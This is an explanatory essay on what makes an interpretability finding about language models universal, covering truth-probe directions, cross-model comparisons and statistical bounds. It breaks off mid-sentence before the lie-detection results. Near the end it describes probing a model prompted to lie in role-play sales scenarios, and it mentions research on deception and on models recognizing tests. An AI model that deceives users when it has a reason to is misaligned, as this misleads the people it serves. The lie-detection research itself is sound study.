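# When a finding about the internal representations of language models can be called universal, and what one prompting setting can show

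## What does it mean to call a finding about a model's internals universal?

Interpretability research studies what a model computes between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, looks for patterns in their activations, the numbers a model computes at a given layer while it processes a text. Researchers have reported such patterns for true and false statements, for deception, and for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. They often call these patterns universal, but they use the word for several different claims, and one measurement can support some of those claims well and others hardly at all.

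### From a text to a direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model's layers then update these lists in sequence. A researcher can copy the list for any token at any layer and treat it as a vector. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fed a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters one factual statement at a time and copied the 4,096 numbers for the final token at layer 12.

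Their choice of token is based on an experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at the end of the statement moved the answer towards "TRUE", which suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement there.

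The simplest way to get a direction from such vectors is to average each class and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model has only two numbers per token, and true statements average (3, 1) while false ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0). To classify a new statement with activations (2.6, 4), we subtract the midpoint between the class averages, (2, 1), which leaves (0.6, 3). Taking the dot product with (2, 0), we get 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1.2, which is positive, so the statement is classified as true. The second number has no effect on the result because the direction's second entry is 0.

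A direction used this way is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high probe accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that property.

Logistic regression, another common method, adjusts a probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible, and it can give a different direction. In this example, the statements in each class scatter around their average with variance 1 on both axes and covariance 0.5, so a high first number tends to come with a high second one. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal scatter in both classes, logistic regression gives the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix.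 For the same activations and labels as before, the result is a vector along (2, −1).

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For (2, 0) and (2, −1), it is 4/(2√5), or about 0.89. Two directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

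Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 5 and 2, and two false ones score 3 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks the negative examples above the positive ones. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on statements containing "not".

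Each question or statement put to the model is an item, and a study's items, with the topics and forms they cover, make up its question set. The template is the fixed wording around every item. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) presented statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." on their own in one condition, and between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" in another. The template is one part of the prompting setting, which also includes the chat format, any system prompt (standing instructions at the head of a conversation) and the token at which the researcher reads the model's internal representations. Changing one part can change another. The bare statement ends in a full stop and the longer version in a colon, so a researcher who always reads at the last token reads at a different token in each.

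Some papers use "template" to mean the sentence pattern that the items share, with different cities and countries filled in. That pattern is part of the question set, and varying it does not change the wording around the items.

Transfer means testing a probe on a question set, template or domain it wasn't trained on. For example, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on the meanings of Spanish words.

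### Five places that a claim leaves open

Nobody can check the claim "language models represent truth as a direction" without first specifying the models, prompt templates, questions, layers and methods of finding the direction.

Specifying which models a finding covers is harder than it looks. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and adds in a footnote that prompts could be a further axis of variation. Trott also notes that the field has no clear principle for deciding what counts as a representative sample of language models. Studies that test five or six models usually use whichever ones were available.

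The choice of layer and method is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe it in a paragraph of set-up. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements lie furthest apart there, relative to the scatter within each class. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used the outputs of attention heads, components inside the layers, because preliminary experiments favoured them. Both choices are reasonable, but each narrows what the result covers.

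The main experiments of these four studies of truth fill the five places quite differently:

| Study | Models | Templates | Questions | Layers | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | three sizes of Llama 2 | bare statement | simple facts in several sentence forms, plus more varied test sets | one per model | three |
| Bürger and colleagues | six, from three families | bare statement, plus scenarios in which the model lies | six topics, in several sentence forms and two languages | one per model | four |
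| Liu and colleagues | three, from two families | one per dataset | 49 datasets in 17 tasks | selected attention heads across layers | two |
| Poulis and colleagues | four, from two families | bare statement and four instructions | city facts, counting, arithmetic | every layer | one |

None of the four teams varied all five places independently. Liu and colleagues came closest to covering a broad range of questions, but they gave each dataset its own template, so when a probe does worse on a new dataset, either the questions or the wording around them could be the cause. Poulis and colleagues separated the questions from the wording, but covered a narrower range of subject matter.

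### What researchers have meant by the word

The idea began with image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same architecture on the same photographs from different random starting values. The networks were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether they had also learned the same features, Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 92% in the fourth layer. Some features recurred reliably across networks, which Li and colleagues called convergent learning, and others did not.

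In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated that phrase as another name for universality, one of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them.) They had seen units that respond to curves in four image networks with different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. "Tasks" here seems to mean what a network is trained to do, since their example is a network trained on pictures of places instead of objects. In the later work on truth, a task is a kind of question put to a trained model.

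For language models, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, state the hypothesis that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. They test a weaker version, in which individual features may differ but the spaces they span have a similar geometry after rotation. The rotation is necessary because each model learns its own axes, so one cannot simply compute a cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in another. Often the vectors also have different numbers of components. In two Llama models that Poulis and colleagues used, they have 3,072 and 4,096.

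"The same direction" in a second model therefore means a corresponding direction, and researchers have to decide what makes it correspond. Trott lists five possibilities: two components may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, stand in the same relations to other components, or occupy a corresponding region of the space.

Papers on truth use "universal" in more than one sense. Bürger and colleagues mean that a similar two-dimensional pattern appears in models from different families, and they treat its generalization across topics and sentence types as a separate contribution. Liu and colleagues use the word for generalization across tasks, asking whether a single boundary inside one model separates correct from incorrect text on many of them. Poulis and colleagues extend the term to layers, levels of difficulty and prompt templates, and conclude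 that truth directions are not universal across templates. All three can be right at once, so readers need to know what each paper means by "universal" before concluding from the titles that two papers disagree.

### Four strengths of claim

The five places fix what a claim ranges over. How much of that range the pattern has to fill is a separate choice. Write *s* for one complete setting: a model, a template, a question set, a layer and a method. Say that the pattern holds in *s* when a probe passes a threshold fixed in advance, such as an AUROC of 0.9. Then a claim can have any of four strengths:

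1. The pattern exists somewhere. It holds in at least one *s*.
2. The pattern holds in the tested setting. It holds in the *s* that researchers examined, for new items of the same kind.
3. The pattern holds in most of a stated population. It holds in more than half, or some other announced share, of all *s* in a set *P*.
4. The pattern holds without exception. It holds in every *s* in *P*.

A universal claim, in the strict sense, covers every member of a stated population *P*, including untested cases. A single sound counterexample refutes it, and even a hundred confirmations do not prove it unless they exhaust *P*. A claim that a pattern exists somewhere needs only one sound experiment to establish it, and failures elsewhere do not refute it. A narrow claim covers only the tested setting, or extends only to cases that someone has shown to be like it.

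Whether a universality claim is true depends on its strength and on *P*, as the figures from Li and colleagues show. In their data, not every unit has a counterpart, even within a single architecture. With 0.5 as the threshold, most units have a counterpart in the first layer of the pair of networks they report (83%), but few do in the fourth (8%). If a paper doesn't name *P*, its claims about most or all cases have no definite content, because "language models" might mean the six that the researchers downloaded or every model that anyone will ever train.

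A claim can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a direction might appear in every model of a family, under one template, for most topics. Such a claim is legitimate, though hard to summarize in a title.

The order of the words also matters. "For every kind of statement there is a direction that separates true from false" allows a different direction for each kind, while "There is a direction that separates true from false for every kind of statement" requires a single direction for all of them. Bürger and colleagues pose the problem as a choice between one general truth direction and several narrow ones, and Liu and colleagues look for a single boundary.

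A low cosine between the truth directions for two kinds of statement does not rule out a direction that works for both. Suppose the step from false to true is (2, 0) for affirmative statements and (0, 2) for negated ones. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe along either one cannot tell true from false for the other kind. But moving from false to true also means moving along (1, 1) for both kinds, so a probe along that direction can separate true from false in each if the scatter is small.

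### An invented study

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose researchers study five language models from three families. A family is a set of models from one developer line that share architecture, training data or both. The researchers write 24 yes/no questions, all about world geography, and the right answer is "yes" for twelve and "no" for the other twelve. Every prompt uses the same template, with an instruction to answer yes or no, then the question, then "Answer:". In each model, the researchers record the activations at the final token in the middle layer. They compute a direction by subtracting the average for the no-questions from the average for the yes-questions. They score each question with a direction computed from the other 23, so that no direction is tested on a question used to compute it.

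In all five models, the yes-questions almost always score higher than the no-questions. The researchers call the five directions similar because the same method produces the same separation at the same relative depth in each model, and they say they have found a universal representation of the right answer.

The paper varied only the models. It used the same template, question set, rule for picking a layer and method of computing the direction with every model. Its abstract doesn't say what population of models, templates or questions it covers, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim is about most cases or all of them.

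## What does agreement across several models show?

The invented geography study varied only its models, so its case for universality rests on five models giving the same result. To judge how strong that evidence is, we need to know first what it means for two models to have the same internal structure, and then how well a few models represent the rest.

### The same structure in different coordinates

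Two networks can carry out the same computation with their units in a different order. If you swap the two units in a two-unit layer, along with the weights into and out of each, the network's output stays the same for every input. But a direction that was (2, 0) before the swap is (0, 2) after it, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, give this symmetry as a reason why even two training runs of one architecture are hard to compare. There is no reason for networks that start from different random values to end up with the same ordering.

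Attention heads raise the same problem. For each token, a head sets how much information the model takes from that token and from each earlier one. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 link adjectives to their nouns in Pythia-14M, a small model with six layers of four heads each. Those head numbers apply only to that model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If the model were retrained from a different starting point, heads 3 and 4 might link adjectives to nouns instead.

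A claim that applies to other models therefore has to describe the heads in some other way. Trott's five "axes of correspondence" are ways to do this, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, illustrate all of them. If "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text and "Marie" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next.

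Two models correspond on the functional axis if they have components that do the same job, such as attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Researchers can check this by disabling the heads and seeing whether the same ability suffers in each model. Trott considers this the only axis strictly necessary for a claim of sameness.

On the developmental axis, the heads must form at a similar point in training across models. Several kinds of specialized circuits, including induction circuits, begin to form after a model has processed roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.

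The positional axis concerns depth, which can be absolute or relative. Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but an eighth of the way through a 48-layer model, so a researcher has to say which kind of depth should match across models.

The relational axis covers a component's connections to other components. For example, an induction head works with a second head that attends from each token to the one before it, and two models correspond on this axis if both contain the pair.

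Finally, the configurational axis concerns whether induction heads in different models occupy corresponding regions of weight or activation space. Trott knew of no study that had examined this.

The geography study tested the same relative depth in every model and found that yes-questions and no-questions separated there, which shows some positional agreement. It doesn't show functional agreement, because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. The study has no evidence on the other three axes. Bürger and colleagues came closer to showing configurational agreement, because they found a two-dimensional pattern in several model families and compared its shape as well as the success of a probe.

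### One simple mechanism in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it and are about the simplest mechanism a language model can have. Trott used models from Pythia, a suite built for research, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random starting values. Trott examined all 36 models at 16 points in training.

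Every model processed sentences from ten English stories. For each head, Trott averaged the attention that went to the preceding token. If A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, then in a sentence of n tokens the head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1).

In a sentence of three tokens, suppose the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first, and the third gives 0.7 to the second. The head then scores 0.8.

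In all four sizes, high-scoring heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, when the models had processed about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single curve to all 36 models, using only the training step as input. The curve explained 95% of the variance in each model's highest score, and the onset fell between steps 512 and 2,000. The models' individual curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models tended to develop 1-back attention slightly earlier and faster, and to reach a higher peak.

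The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Models of different sizes matched even less well, with only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different measure, dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one. The developmental findings stayed the same under this measure.

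The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all these curves start low, rise and level off, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times. The narrow window for the onset is better evidence. Even so, all 36 models learned from the same data, and Trott recorded where the heads direct attention without testing what the models do with the result. He chose such similar models deliberately, reasoning that if findings generalize at all, they should generalize across models this alike.

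### Neurons and heads across retrainings

The 1-back result concerns a mechanism that Trott picked because it was likely to recur. An earlier paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), measured how many of all the neurons in a model had counterparts in other models. The researchers compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and, for every neuron in the first, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

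Among tens of thousands of candidate neurons, a fairly high correlation can occur by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8 against a baseline of 0.2 would pass, with an excess of 0.6. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model. These figures depend on the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no principled way to set it. They also chose the most favourable conditions they could by comparing models with the same architecture and training data, so models that differ in more than their seed would probably share fewer neurons.

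The five models may still represent the same things. A model can represent a concept along a direction that combines many neurons, and the combination can differ between models that hold the same information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether two networks contain the same information from whether matching components perform the same function, and their neuron count addresses the second question. Truth probes depend on the information, so they could succeed in every model even when only one neuron in eighty has a counterpart.

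Bali and colleagues similarly found that individual components, in this case attention heads, varied much more between copies of a model than the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They trained 26 small architectures, most of them 50 times from different seeds, and compared attention heads by where each head directed attention on the same prompts. This comparison doesn't require the models to share coordinates, because attention runs between tokens and every model received the same tokens. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, then averaged the similarity over the copies. In an architecture with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

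This result is encouraging for most work on truth directions, which uses the residual stream, but less so for probes on individual attention heads, such as those of Liu and colleagues. However, it comes from models with at most 124 million parameters, and the heads were least stable in the middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract properties. Training with AdamW, a common method that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads considerably more alike between copies.

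Models with different architectures can share some internal structure. *Towards Universality* compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with Mamba models, which process text by a different mechanism. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and reports that most features are similar in the two designs. The Mamba models also had induction circuits with a structure analogous to those in transformers. These similarities are in the features and in how components connect, since Mamba models have no attention heads to match with a transformer's.

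### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality hypothesis into two versions. The strong version is that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while the weak version is that models follow common principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested the two versions on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The easiest example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. A network can solve this by turning each number into an angle. It picks a frequency k, represents the number a by the angle 2πka/113, and adds the angles for a and b. It then scores each possible answer c by

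cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. Because 113 is prime, this is true for every whole number k from 1 to 56. A network can add the scores from several frequencies to make the right answer stand out more.

Earlier work had found this method in a network that learned clock addition. Chughtai and colleagues showed that it is a special case of a more general algorithm, which also covers problems such as combining the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their networks consistently learned the general algorithm, but changing the random seed was enough to change which frequencies a network used (or their equivalent in other groups), how many it used, and the order in which it learned them. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and concluded that interpreting one network is not enough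 to understand the others.

Models sometimes differ even in the principle they use to solve a task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence on universal circuits mixed. It cites components that recur in many models, but also two models that started from different random values and learned qualitatively different circuits for clock addition.

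Most cross-model claims about truth are weak in this sense because researchers compute a new direction in each model. If this works in every model, each one has some direction that separates true statements from false ones. These directions may differ in what else they respond to and in which components produce them. To test a stronger claim, researchers could fit a map between two models' activations on unrelated texts, use it to carry the truth direction from one model to the other, and check whether the direction still separates true from false there. This test would be harder to pass because the second model's labelled statements would play no part in choosing the direction.

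### Counting models

Weak universality is still a claim about every model in a population, and researchers test only a few. Suppose a share p of the population has the pattern, and researchers draw N models independently and at random. The chance that all N have it is p^N. If only half of the population had the pattern, all five models in a sample of five would show it about 3% of the time. Finding it in five out of five is therefore evidence against a share as low as half.

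The usual 95% standard keeps every value of p that would give the observed result at least a 5% chance. The lowest such value solves p^N = 0.05, so the lower bound on the share is

p = 0.05^(1/N).

| Models tested, all with the pattern | Lower bound on its share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Five successes out of five are thus compatible with a pattern that is missing from 45% of models. They barely support the claim that more than half have it. If nine models show the pattern and a tenth doesn't, the lower bound on the share of models that have it is 61%, compared with 74% if all ten show it.

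The bound is a worst case, and sometimes there are reasons to expect better. Trott argues that mechanisms closely tied to a model's training objective are good candidates for generalization. Language models learn to predict the next token, and keeping track of earlier tokens helps with that, so finding 1-back heads in only a few models is reason to expect them in a new one. It is less clear how far this argument extends to a direction for truth, because predicting text often requires knowing which statements are true but also requires predicting what people say when they are wrong.

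The calculation assumes that the models are a random draw from the population and that they are independent. Interpretability studies rarely meet either assumption. On the first, Trott notes that, with some exceptions such as the Pythia suite, the available models serve particular research or commercial interests, and their developers did not necessarily aim to cover the space of possible models.

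### Ten models that count as three

Many downloadable models are fine-tunes, copies of a base model that someone has trained further on a smaller dataset. Others learned partly from the outputs of a stronger model, a procedure called distillation. Most developers of large models also start with much the same public web text. In each case, if one model has a pattern, a related model is more likely to have it too.

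Suppose ten tested models are four fine-tunes of one base model, three of a second and three of a third. If fine-tuning never creates or removes the pattern, the ten results count as only three independent ones. The lower bound then falls from 74% to 37% and applies to the share of base models with the pattern. If fine-tuning often changes whether a model has the pattern, the ten results provide more evidence than three would. The six models that Bürger and colleagues studied give a bound of 61% if we count each model separately, and 37% if we count each of their three families once.

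Models in a family can also share a design choice that shapes their circuits. In the older attention design, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors that govern where a head can attend and what it can copy. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, so disabling that set disrupts all of them. A circuit that appears in every model of a family might therefore be a product of this choice, and testing more sizes from the same family would not reveal that.

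Many developers don't disclose their training data, so it is hard to measure directly how related two models are. The models' mistakes offer indirect evidence. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found enough structure in the wrong answers of language models to sort the models into a taxonomy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, then studied a much larger sample from two public leaderboards. On one of them, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

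Models from the same company or with the same base architecture were more likely to agree when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues took company and architecture into account, so choosing the best model from each developer may not give independent cases. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. Grouping models by developer would put Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 in separate families, but they gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

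Models with no shared history can still make similar errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and an answer key can itself be wrong. Either would make unrelated models agree more often than random choice predicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. But it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Correlations of this kind are a reason to doubt that models are independent, but they don't show how many independent cases a set of models should count as. They also concern answers, and models could agree more or less in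 their answers than in their activations.

Dependence weakens some claims more than others. If the stated population is transformers trained on public web text, it is no defect that every model in the sample learned from web text. The sample can support a claim about that population, but it cannot show whether the pattern would appear in a model trained on something else, or whether the pattern is necessary for a model to be capable. Much of the interest in universality comes from those two questions. For example, the Platonic representation hypothesis says that larger models converge on similar representations as they learn from more data, but common data is an obvious rival explanation for the convergence.

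### How many languages make a universal?

Linguists have debated the same inference for much longer. When every language they have examined has some property, they often take it to be universal, and some then explain it by how human minds process or learn language. Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, asked how many languages it would take to justify calling a property universal. They used 138 features from WALS, a large atlas of the world's languages, and drew simulated samples to see how often a sample misses a variant that exists, which would lead a linguist to wrongly conclude that the variant is impossible.

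To keep that error down to 5%, they needed between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages, depending on how they drew the samples. *Beyond universals*, by the linguist Bickel, repeats this result and their rule of thumb of examining at least 500 independent languages. This is far more than the 59 cases in the table above, because 59 successes still allow for exceptions in 5% of the population. If one language in a hundred has an unusual feature, a random sample of 59 misses it 55% of the time, and a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time.

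Spanish and Italian do not count as two languages in this calculation because they are related. WALS contains only 212 language families, and even those are not fully independent, so Piantadosi and Gibson doubt that anyone could find 500 independent languages. They add that the cases need to be independent only with respect to the feature being studied. Two fine-tunes of one base model might therefore count as separate cases in a study of how models represent a request they should refuse, because fine-tuning often changes that representation, but not in a study of how they represent plural nouns.

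In *On Edge*, a 2014 message, Bickel also objects to universals drawn from samples because we don't know the population. The languages we can study descend from those that survived when human numbers were very low, tens of thousands of years ago, and we can only guess what other languages were like. The population of possible language models is just as hard to specify, and most of its members don't exist yet.

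Bickel also criticizes a way of protecting universals from counterexamples. It seemed possible to describe the sounds of Gokana, a language of Nigeria, without syllables. A later analysis kept syllables as a universal by adding special restrictions for Gokana. Bickel finds this sort of defence somewhat arbitrary. Interpretability researchers can do something similar without noticing. If a probe fails in a sixth model, they may try another layer, another token or another way of computing the direction until one works. The search may be reasonable, since models differ in where they store information. But if researchers search only after a failure and don't set a stopping point in advance, no model can count as an exception.

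Linguists have more recently settled for claims weaker than exceptionless laws. The Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025) describes a study in which a team led by Annemarie Verkerk and Russell Gray tested 191 proposed universals on more than 1,700 languages. The team used a statistical model that accounted for common descent and geography, instead of picking a few languages that seemed unrelated. About a third of the proposed universals had statistical support, and those patterns had evolved repeatedly in different parts of the world. This is evidence for strong tendencies, which hold in most cases but not all.

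Interpretability researchers could do the same with a reliable family tree of models, but developers publish too little about their training data for anyone to draw one. Unlike linguists, however, they can repeat the history by retraining a model. If a pattern appeared in all 50 retrainings of one small architecture, like those that Bali and colleagues produced, the lower bound on the share of retrainings with that pattern would be 94%. That bound would apply only to further retrainings of the same architecture on the same data.

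### One template for every model

Even if researchers find the pattern in 299 independent models, they have tested only one of the five things the claim generalizes over, the models. If they used the same template, question set, layer rule and method throughout, they have a sample of one for each of the other four.

The formula for models also applies to templates. With one template, drawn at random, the lower bound on the share of templates that show the pattern is 5%, however many models the researchers test. With ten models and ten templates, for example, a study that tests every model under one template covers only 10 of the 100 combinations. All ten tests could succeed even if the pattern appeared in none of the other 90.

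There is some evidence that agreement between models depends on the text they process. Bali and colleagues repeated their comparison of attention heads in the same models with prompts of 5 to 50 tokens, and the similarity between copies fell sharply as the prompts got longer. In the geography study, all five models received the same instruction and the same final "Answer:". If the separation between yes-questions and no-questions depends on that wording, a sixth model given the same wording would probably show it too, so testing one would not reveal the dependence.

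## Does a pattern found on one kind of question hold for others?

The geography study tested its five models only on short questions about places, so its results can't show whether the direction it found separates right answers from wrong ones on any subject or depends on something peculiar to those questions. Researchers who look for truth directions have disagreed about which of these they have found, and a warning about the problem predates most of their work.

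### One neuron, three interpretations

BERT, an early language model, can represent a sentence as 768 numbers from its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether each of these numbers, which they call neurons, had a meaning people could recognize. They ran 164,246 Quora questions through the model, and the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. When they used Wikipedia passages instead, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In online novels, the top sentences described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

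Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten top sentences. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Across four text collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. A clear pattern in one collection was poor evidence that the neuron had a meaning of its own, because random directions produced patterns about as often.

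Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by where the sentences lie in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other. The sentences that score highest along any direction come from one edge of the region, so they tend to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global concept directions, along which a concept becomes more common from any starting point, from dataset-level directions, along which it does so only in the region that one dataset occupies.

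Researchers are less likely to see what they hope to see in truth probes, because they score the probes against labels. But a probe can separate true from false statements very well on its own dataset and still rely on a direction specific to that dataset.

### Simple facts and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark asked whether models have one representation of truth for statements that differ in topic and structure. They kept the statements simple so that a failure would not just mean the model didn't know the answer. Their datasets included 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words, 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". In the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on the number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with each of three training methods. The two topics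 have little in common except that the statements are true or false, so this is good evidence for a truth direction that is broader than one dataset.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network as a probe on statements about several subjects, and it worked on a subject they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this and then inserted "not" into the statements. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), the probe lost roughly 20% of its accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

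Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be how closely two names are associated. "Beijing" is closely associated with "China" but not with "Peru". True statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" pair closely associated names, so a direction for close association would separate them from false ones. Adding "not" swaps which statements are true but leaves the associations unchanged, so the same direction would then rank false statements above true ones. The invented geography study has this weakness if its yes-questions are like "Is Lima in Peru?" and its no-questions are like "Is Lima in Kenya?"

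Probes might also be detecting probable text rather than truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of a city statement correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave it, but for negated city statements the correlation was −0.63. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether its last token was likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

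The directions separating true from false statements lined up across datasets "often, but not always". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion model, nearly perpendicular further on, and similar in later layers. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better, sometimes to datasets that resembled neither.

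Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial facts cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Adding more topics of the same kind would not help, because widely known truths about chemistry are also commonly believed.

### Two directions behind one failure

Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by splitting the truth signal in two. They write the activations for a statement about topic *i* approximately as

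â = μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

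The earlier example of perpendicular steps, (2, 0) for affirmative statements and (0, 2) for negated ones, fits this equation if t_G = (0.5, 0.5) and t_P = (0.5, −0.5). Going from false to true changes τ by 2, so the step is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones.

A researcher who trains only on affirmative statements cannot tell t_G from t_P, because p is always 1. The difference of means then points along their sum, t_G + t_P. How well this works on negated statements depends on the dot product

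(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two vectors are equally long, the result is zero and the probe is useless on negated statements. The probe ranks these statements backwards if t_P is longer, and works to some extent if t_G is longer. The 13-billion-parameter model would fit this account if t_P were longer in its early layers and t_G in its later ones.

Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from each topic, which let them estimate both vectors by least squares. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They then added statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German. After they averaged away the variation unrelated to truth, two dimensions still captured most of what remained. In the raw activations, these two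 dimensions accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

They also removed both dimensions and trained a new probe on city statements. It still separated true city statements from false ones, but failed on other topics. The model's activations therefore contained features that went with truth only for cities, alongside the general direction. A study that used only city statements could have found either the general direction or one of these city-specific features.

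A harder test used 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent is selling a house that may have termites. Bürger and colleagues generated 208 replies with the same Llama 3 model and scored the probes on the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguously truthful replies. The probes had learned only from simple factual statements. Their average accuracies were:

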